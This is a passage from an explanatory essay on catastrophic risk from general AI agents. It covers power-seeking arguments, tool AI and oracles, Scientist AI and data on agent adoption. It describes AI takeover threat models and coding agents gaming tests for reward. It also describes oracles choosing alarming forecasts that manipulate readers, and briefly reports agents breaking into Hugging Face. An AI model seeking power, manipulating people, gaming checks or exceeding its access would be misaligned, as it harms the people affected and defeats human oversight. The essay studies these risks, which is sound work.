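Only the coding agent, a kind of system programmers use every day, scores well in every column. That doesn't mean it will cause a catastrophe, because Bengio and colleagues present the three properties as necessary for this kind of danger, and each is a matter of degree.

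The chat assistant and the coding agent may run on the same model. Carlsmith's properties would distinguish them less clearly, because a system that can only answer questions could still count as an agentic planner. Treating affordances as a separate property makes it easier to see what changes when a company connects its chatbot to the internet. Developers could withhold tools or narrow a system's knowledge, but they could also try to build a broadly intelligent system without goals, as Bengio and colleagues propose with "Scientist AI".

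### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith also estimated the probability that dangerous systems of this kind will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the final result if only that premise's estimate were doubled, up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

| Premise | Estimate | Running product | Final result if this estimate doubles |
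|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 10.3% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
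| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Halving any one estimate halves the result to 2.6 per cent. Doubling both of the 40 per cent estimates raises it to 20.6 per cent, and halving both lowers it to 1.3 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, an increase that doubling either of the 40 per cent estimates would produce.

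Multiplying probabilities like this has weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith lists. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so a longer argument tends to produce a smaller number. They may also find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound for power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. A shorter version with three premises also came to about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith made those estimates after getting used to the longer one.

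Carlsmith gave the second premise a 20 per cent chance of being false, partly because he thought collections of narrow, highly specialised programs might do most of the valuable work, leaving no need for strategically aware planners. Since then, companies have put a great deal of effort into general agents and AI has advanced quickly, so his estimates for the first two premises now look low. If both premises were certain, the product of all his estimates would be 9.9 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth premises, which concern whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

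### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis slides from the claim that something would be valuable to have to the claim that it is rational to pursue. Most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way. Some reply that gaining resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which the thesis was supposed to do without.

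Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. Suppose that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, so that its desire for each possible outcome is a random number. Given any two options with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some become likelier choices than others, and one factor is how much each leaves to chance. If the random numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve), Gallow measures this for an act A with the quantity

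‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that outcome W follows from A. An act with one certain outcome scores 1. An act with four equally likely outcomes scores √(4 × (1/4)²) = 0.5. The value of the uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle, while the value of the certain act is a single random number, which is more often very high or very low. The best option on a list is therefore more likely to be one that leaves little to chance.

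Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. For a new and disruptive agent, staying in operation might even leave more to chance than shutting down. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

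This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every goal leads to a takeover, but the result is not very comforting. Gallow calculates that an agent with random desires has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any particular option out of three, and at least a 12.5 per cent chance out of four. Few people would accept those odds if one of the options were to disempower humanity.

Tarsney (2025) similarly argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney's main reply to the sceptics is that the idea of power as a convergent goal has some truth to it. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about everything that another does, and more. An agent with random goals will never do worse in the more powerful position and will often do better.

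But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two powers. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises the probability of one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others at a sixth. An agent that considers one outcome worthless and the other three perfect will choose the veto, which guarantees it a perfect result. If it considers only one outcome perfect, it will choose the boost, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. We therefore can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

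Near-absolute power is different, because an agent that could bring about almost anything could satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining such power than that of one surrounded by strong rivals. In a world like today's, even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and pursuing it is risky. This is a good reason to expect the danger to depend on the balance of power between AI systems and everyone else, as well as on the systems' goals.

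Tarsney also points out that one agent's gain in power doesn't have to be another's loss. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, every one of them has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Instrumental convergence therefore threatens people mainly if an AI's goals conflict with theirs.

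### Does the evidence point to a catastrophic degree of power-seeking?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge. The weakest is that power would help agents reach many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will probably pursue power. The argument for existential risk needs the strongest claim, that many agents will probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad gives the example of money, which he would find useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank to get, even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

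Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the best-known attempt, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. So a state is powerful if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

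A simplified case shows how their theorem works. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that has two places where it could stay. The three possible outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the highest reward is in the room, so most of these goals favour the room over shutdown because it offers more options.

One of Thorstad's three main objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best strategies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Another is that a designer could use the same counting to favor shutdown. If shutdown led to ten of the 12 possible end states, all ten of them harmless, such as counting sheep forever, the best reward would lie on the shutdown side ten times out of 12. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or a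 sensible agent would see that the ten states are much alike, and we could infer little about its choices from the counting.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the number of dangerous goals an AI could have is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one. Similarly, a person who prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her could, mathematically, have had the opposite preference, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But upbringing and moral learning made this person likely to turn out decent.

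These are strong objections to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophe, but they don't show that AI agents would be safe. Their safety depends on how reliably training produces acceptable goals, which counting can't settle. The argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that, before first releasing a new agent, developers would find it hard to be very confident that they had trained out any tendency to seek power. Tarsney sets out this premise but does not defend it.

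Bengio and colleagues suggest a source of power-seeking that does not rely on random goals. Developers train agents to earn reward, and an agent that came to value reward itself could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever awards it, then stopping people from taking that control back. But Thorstad points out that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it value them. It may instead learn a rich set of internal processes that happen to earn rewards.

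Gallow and Thorstad both dispute the inference that a system will seek great power because it has goals. Neither shows that a system without goals would be just as dangerous. If they are right, general agents are less likely to attempt a takeover than Bostrom feared, and dangers that don't depend on such an attempt, including misuse, make up a larger share of the total risk.

### Are agents built on language models safer?

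The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that "language agents" reduce the risk of catastrophe. A language agent receives its objective in ordinary language, and a language model works out a plan. Software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. As Tarsney summarises their view, language agents are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and therefore less dangerous.

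Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game, and it also learned to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had learned only from rewards, which couldn't show it what its trainers intended. A language model, by contrast, has learned from vast amounts of human writing and can easily explain why someone would want the chests opened.

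Thorstad uses this argument against a well-known example from Stuart Russell. In the example, a superintelligent system receives the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that goal and to say whether it would do the same. It refused, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering.

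The exchange shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. This makes Russell's story less plausible as an account of a language agent, which would have to ignore something it plainly understood. But a reply in a conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do during weeks of work with powerful tools, when the moral problem might be less obvious and nobody would be asking about it. An agent could also understand why a plan is wrong and not be motivated to avoid it, just as a swindler may know exactly why fraud is wrong.

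Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared language agents with agents that learn their goals through reinforcement learning. Today's leading agents are both, because developers start with a model trained on human text and then use large amounts of reinforcement learning to make it better at programming, mathematics and long tasks. The later training doesn't necessarily erase the model's understanding of what people mean, so these agents still have an advantage over one that knows only keys and chests.

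Rewarding an agent for results brings back the problem that instructions in ordinary language were supposed to avoid. If a programming agent earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to pass them by any available means, including ones its user would hate. Its behavior then depends on the habits that earned rewards in training as well as on the user's instructions. People can still read the agent's written plans, but rewarding the final result does not train the agent to make those plans describe accurately how it works.

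Heavy reinforcement learning therefore weakens the argument considerably but does not refute it. How much safety remains depends on what developers reward and how well they check the results. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were built on language models, so starting from a model that understands human instructions is not enough to keep an agent within bounds.

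## Can a general system be limited to giving advice?

If a coding agent is more dangerous than a chat assistant mainly because it can act, a simple precaution is to build a system with broad knowledge that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. One version of this idea is tool AI, which works out and displays options but takes no action itself. Another is the oracle, which can only answer questions. If either worked, people could have the benefit of general intelligence without building agents that act on it.

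### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Karnofsky accused the institute of assuming without argument that AGI would be an agent. The passage, which another reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its model. The program considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but it has no goal that tricking a driver would serve.

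Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. Their second steps differ:

- A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well.
- An agent carries out A.

Suppose a hospital wants the operating timetable that treats the most patients each week. It could use a tool, which only recommends a timetable, or an agent, which also carries it out. Either program might find that it can treat the most patients by cancelling every long operation. The tool would display this timetable, and a manager would see the problem and add a condition, whereas the agent would start cancelling operations.

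Karnofsky argued that in almost all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the action. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud. He therefore thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". A tool differed from the oracles in earlier writing on AI safety, which were usually agents that people had confined. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no motive to hide the mistake.

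Some people had told Karnofsky that a planner would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool could take its data as fixed and report what further data would help. People could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that this was safe. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but thought the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thought a theory of how to give agents good goals would not help much, because anyone reckless enough to launch an agent to gain power would probably ignore the theory.

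### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that tool AI sounds safe only because people describe it in ordinary English. A general version of Google Maps would have to understand what its user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, search for good plans and explain them. Nobody knew how to write a program that could do any of this at a superhuman level, and Yudkowsky thought each step could go wrong in ways that are easy to miss when the system is called a "tool".

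Google Maps picks from the roads on a map, but a general planner cannot list every possible action and score them all. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about thirty years to establish that every starting position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some need all 20, and they had to invent new mathematics and write new programs to do it. A planner that could outdo them would have to do original research and write code. The tool's first step, searching for plans, would therefore already require much of the ability that people fear in an agent.

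The system's explanation of its advice poses an even harder problem. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, its users may have no way to check. Designers could require explanations that people find convincing, but the system would then search for whatever convinces people. Designers could instead reward it for accurate predictions, but Yudkowsky used an example from a reader to show how this might fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The patient's death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

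Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. A car's stability control brakes individual wheels without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without a person approving each one. People notice the programs that display options because they use those programs directly.

Karnofsky was right that showing people a plan before it is carried out gives them a chance to refuse it. That chance is more valuable when they can easily judge the plan. If a system claims to have found the factors of a huge number, anyone can check quickly by multiplying them. There is no such test for a ten-year economic plan, so its readers would be relying on the system's own account of the plan's effects. Advice from a system much more capable than its users is therefore safest in fields where answers are hard to find but easy to check.

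Karnofsky later lost confidence in the argument, and *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky 2016) gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, whereas the 2012 argument had relied on a tool that could show its reasoning. Karnofsky had also guessed that experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they saw the importance of the distinction between tools and agents, but no AI researcher whose response he saw to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used that distinction against the book. He did not give up the idea of tool AI altogether, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

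### Answers that make themselves true

Advice changes the world when people follow it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that even Google Maps alters the traffic it reports on, because many drivers take the routes it displays. A recommended road may fill up and become slow, making the recommendation wrong. Other predictions are self-fulfilling, which is a particular problem for oracles.

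In their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. If training has given an oracle a goal, such as being right, the oracle can pursue that goal through what it tells people.

Suppose a weak bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this month, and regulators ask an oracle for a forecast that they will publish. If the oracle answers 10 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance remains 10 per cent. If it answers 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Either forecast would be well calibrated.

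Now suppose that training penalises the oracle by the square of its error. The error is the gap between its forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If q is the true chance of failure, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099 for the alarming one. The alarming forecast's penalty is about a ninth as large because issuing it makes the bank's collapse nearly certain, and more certain outcomes are easier to predict. An oracle that minimised its expected penalty would therefore choose the alarming forecast, even if it had no hostility towards the bank.

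In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. The oracle first commits to an answer. A random draw then seals the answer in, say, one case out of a hundred. Nobody reads a sealed answer, and the oracle receives a score for it once the outcome is known. If people read the answer, the oracle receives the same fixed score whatever happens.

| Forecast | Chance of failure if customers read it | Expected penalty when every forecast counts | Expected penalty when only sealed forecasts count |
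|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.88 |

The last column gives the average penalty in the sealed cases, where nobody reads the forecast, so even an alarming one leaves the bank's chance of failure at 10 per cent. In these cases, the honest answer's penalty is about a tenth of the alarming forecast's. The oracle cannot improve its score by influencing a reader, because its score varies only when nobody reads its answer.

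This removes the incentive to manipulate, but it limits what people can ask. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is useful for a bank's prospects but much less useful for a question such as "What will happen if we follow your plan?" People must also be able to learn the true outcome without reading the answer. If they respond to a sealed answer by asking the same question again, they will probably read the second reply, so the oracle could still influence the outcome used to score its first answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed an oracle that picks from a short list of answers, which leaves it little room to include a persuasive message. In the bank example, though, even a choice between two forecasts would be enough to cause a run.

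### The price of keeping a person in the loop

A safe adviser would do little good if everybody preferred an agent. Gwern expects people to prefer agents, and gives one economic reason and one based on how AI systems learn.

The economic argument is that people usually want results. A driver would rather arrive than read good directions, and a bank would rather make a profitable trade than receive advice about a price that has already changed. A person who has to approve each action also slows everything down. Suppose that human review takes a share h of the time in some process, and that better AI makes the rest of the process s times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the gain for the whole process:

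Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h.

| Share of time spent on review | AI part 10 times faster | AI part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Gwern gives the example of a trading firm where a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the firm's speed, leaving it at a crippling disadvantage against rivals without an overseer.

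The pressure to remove the reviewer also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to write a piece of code and a programmer takes one minute to check it. Removing the check would make the process only 11 per cent faster. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in 5.4 seconds, but the programmer still takes a minute. Removing the check would then make the process about twelve times faster.

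The reviewer may become less useful at the same time, because a person who can no longer judge the system's choices slows it down without making it safer. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. Later they chose between moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

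The formula is correct, but it matters most where decisions take seconds. If a drug trial lasts five years and a committee spends a week reviewing the plan, review takes about 0.4 per cent of the time and limits the speed-up to about 260 times. Companies can also review only a sample of actions, or only the risky ones, and several people can review in parallel. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

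Gwern claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run. For example, a system might need to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a material melts. If it can choose each test, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests. A system that receives results for settings in random order would usually need hundreds. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, provided it has learned when acting is unhelpful.

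Gwern counts very different things as "actions". One is attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Every modern chatbot uses attention, but this does not make it an agent that might resist shutdown. Choosing the next temperature to test is closer to real agency, though a person could still run the test, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection. Gwern is right that there is no sharp boundary between a program's internal choices and its effects on the world. But the learning argument shows only that intelligence benefits from some freedom of choice, and a system could have much of that freedom without access to bank accounts or other people's computers.

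### General ability from many bounded services

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* instead describes AI development leading to many services that together can do anything a superintelligent agent could, although none of them is such an agent. Each service has a defined task, a budget and a time limit. One might translate documents, another design computer chips and a third check the designs for errors. Only the collection as a whole has general ability, and it includes services for developing new ones.

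A company that wanted a factory could get competing designs from several services. Other services would estimate the costs and check for safety problems, and managers would choose a design. More services, each with a limited job, would then help with construction. On this view, even very rapid improvement in AI would not need a program that rewrites itself. Researchers already use AI to help develop better AI, and Drexler expects them to automate more of that work step by step while they continue to decide what to build.

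Drexler also separates knowledge from goals, so a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task. A good translator, for example, needs to know about law, medicine and jokes, but does not need a plan for the world. To prevent services from colluding, Drexler suggests using systems with different training and no shared memory, and having some criticise the others' proposals. A dishonest proposal would then succeed only if the critics independently made matching false statements.

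One criticism is that the limits would be easy to remove. Anyone with access to the services could create a general agent by connecting them to a planning program with a lasting goal. Drexler does not deny that people could do this, but thinks they would gain little, because the services would already provide the same abilities. That reply is less convincing when someone wants results without paying managers to choose between options.

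Critics also doubt that long projects can be divided into short tasks. A chief executive has to remember why the company made a decision three years ago and notice when a problem in one department affects another. Every handover between services loses some of this information. Large human organisations cope with such losses, so a group of services might too, but a single system that kept track of everything could have an advantage.

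Events since 2019 have only partly matched Drexler's forecast. Developers reached broad ability by training large general models, not by assembling thousands of specialised programs, and the same model can now translate, write code and explain a contract. But people mostly use these models in separate sessions with a definite task, which resembles Drexler's services. A model with general knowledge can therefore do bounded work, though nothing forces users to keep the work bounded.

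Some campaigners go further and claim that narrow AI could deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI, so a ban on general agents would sacrifice little. Their best example is AlphaFold. Working out the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years, but by 2022 Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. Reading medical scans, forecasting the weather and finding new materials are also well-defined problems that a specialised program can handle very well with no knowledge of politics or computer security.

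Amdahl's law also weakens this claim. If finding a protein's structure took a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, an instant answer would make the whole process only 11 per cent faster. Somebody would still have to choose the protein, design the molecule, run the trials and deal with whatever went wrong. More narrow programs could speed up more steps, but connecting the steps is general work. The campaigners' claim is therefore strongest for scientific problems that people can state precisely, and weakest for doing whole jobs that people now do, the use that attracts the most investment.

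### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for a general system without agency is Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose to keep intelligence high while removing goals and restricting the system's output to probabilities. It would have two main parts:

- The world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and gives each theory a weight.
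- The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that Y is correct.

For example, X might describe a patient's symptoms and Y might be "the patient has pneumonia". The output would be a number, such as 0.7. The inference machine would keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan forward.

The weights follow Bayesian statistics. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and is simple, and each additional bit needed to state it halves its starting weight. A theory that takes ten more bits to state than a rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and must fit the data much better to reach the same weight. The system then averages the theories' predictions instead of picking one theory. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one implies that a new drug would harm 40 per cent of patients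 while the other implies that it would harm none. The system's estimate of the share harmed is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20 per cent. An ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and predict that the drug is safe.

Scientist AI would also learn from human writing differently from a language model, which learns to continue a text as its author would, even if that author lies or wants power. Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a statement and separately estimate whether the statement is true, so it could learn from a dishonest author without imitating one. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader, because the data and the theories fix a single correct probability for each question. A real system would only approximate that probability, but they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

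The proposal's answer to self-fulfilling predictions resembles the counterfactual oracle. The system could, for instance, forecast an election as though it did not exist or had no influence on anyone. A second copy could withhold a forecast likely to change the result.

Bengio and colleagues openly admit that people could misuse the system. Someone could ask it how to build a biological weapon or write effective propaganda. They also explain how a user could turn it into an agent:

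1. A program asks which action would be most likely to achieve some goal.
2. The program carries out that action.
3. It adds the result to its next question and starts again.

The predictor might still have no goals of its own, but the combination would pursue one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of Scientist AI could estimate the probability of harm from each question or answer and block those above a set limit. They also call for laws and international agreements, one reason being that the person running the system could remove the block. Scientist AI is meant to prevent a system from acquiring goals nobody gave it, and it offers much less protection from someone who deliberately supplies a goal.

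### LawZero's progress in 2026

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its main result in 2026 is a mathematical argument about the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on a property called consequence invariance, which requires that training never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but those effects must not influence its current training. The penalty in the bank example would break this rule if it depended on what happened after customers read the forecast.

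They define a predictor as dangerous if it would make some serious harm too likely even when a safety filter checks its answers. The harm must be one that takes many coordinated errors or some very large ones, so that a single ordinary mistake would not cause it. They then prove a bound:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R depends on sorting all possible predictors into bands by how well they do on the training objective. It is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up of any band before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within a band. With invented figures of one in a trillion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

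The bands are important because the rarity of dangerous predictors would prove little by itself. Nearly all untrained neural networks are useless, yet training reliably finds useful ones. The argument has to be that, among predictors that do equally well in training, few are dangerous and training has no tendency to pick those few. Consequence invariance makes this plausible because a predictor gains nothing in training from the harm it could do later. But the theorem assumes a limit on C, and the argument for a small R is informal, so the proof does not establish that a real system would be safe.

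The paper also handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently from the 2025 proposal. It treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. In the bank example, the predictor would find that forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent would each be accurate if published. Separate code would then choose between them using explicit rules, such as a preference for the safer forecast. People could audit these rules and object to the resulting choice about the bank's future.

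The argument by Bengio and colleagues does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but do not give a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges most of these limits and adds that LawZero is researching how to extend the predictor into agentic systems. LawZero set out to offer an alternative to agents but now expects its predictor to form part of some. It plans to keep any agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor as a check.

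In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for work on this idea. Philanthropic backers had started LawZero with $40 million. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026. They would first be used to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. Until these products exist, nobody can test whether a predictor of this kind would be as capable as a leading language model.

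### What people chose to use

Developers and their customers have moved quickly towards agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Here a "tool" is a function that an agent can call, such as one that sends an email, which is almost the opposite of what Karnofsky means by the word. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting AI models to other software, and developers publish them in packages called servers.

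Stein sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or moving money. Stein also separated narrow tools, such as one that can only send a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a web browser.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
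| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same share for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools as a share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers that show signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Gwern's economic forecast fits these figures much better than Karnofsky's default picture does. When people connected AI to other software, they increasingly chose software that let it act, and 94 per cent of general-purpose server downloads included some ability to act. The last row also suggests that agents are helping to expand what other agents can do.

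The figures are less precise than they look. A download does not prove that anyone used a tool, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers. Stein also counted each download of a server as a use of every tool on it. Of all published tools, regardless of downloads, only 36 per cent were for action and about half were for perception. The study covers only tools for agents, so it cannot show how many people still prefer to ask a chatbot for advice and do the work themselves.

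People still limit what agents can do in some settings. Stein cites a survey in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Software development and other computing work accounted for 90 per cent of server downloads. An agent's work is relatively easy to check in programming, because programmers can test its code and undo most of its changes. In medicine, the public tools that Stein found would let an agent process images but not authorise a prescription.

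## Can a model trained to predict text become an agent?

Most agents that people now connect to browsers, files and payment systems run on language models, which are first trained to predict text. The third premise of the argument for fearing general agents is that a system that only produces text does not act. Some critics go further and doubt that a language model could ever become a dangerous agent, because they think it rearranges what people have written and lacks the understanding needed to plan. If they are right, today's chatbots are not a step towards the systems the argument describes.

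### The sceptics' case

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the critics' best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. On this view, a language model combines words according to patterns in its training text, without understanding them. Such a program would make a poor agent, since an agent has to deal with situations that nobody has written about. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, accept Bender and colleagues' warning that models pick up the biases of the web, but reject the idea that they merely produce the likeliest next word.

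Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has a different objection. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he thinks language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds an alternative. In November 2026 he supported his view with a calculation, which IT之家's Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) describes. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, pieces of text about a word long that take up about three bytes each. This is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second.

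Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in at least as much raw data through sight as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

LeCun also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help. In a speech in Seoul, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most of the physical world is much harder to predict. His alternative is a "world model", which would learn physical rules and causes to predict the results of possible actions. He and Randall Balestriero released a study in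 late October that supports this approach. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports their finding that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

The calculation is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, whereas text is a condensed record of what people have observed and worked out. People blind from birth also become fully intelligent without those 115 terabytes. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots and cars than for agents that work on computers, whose surroundings are mostly code, commands and error messages.

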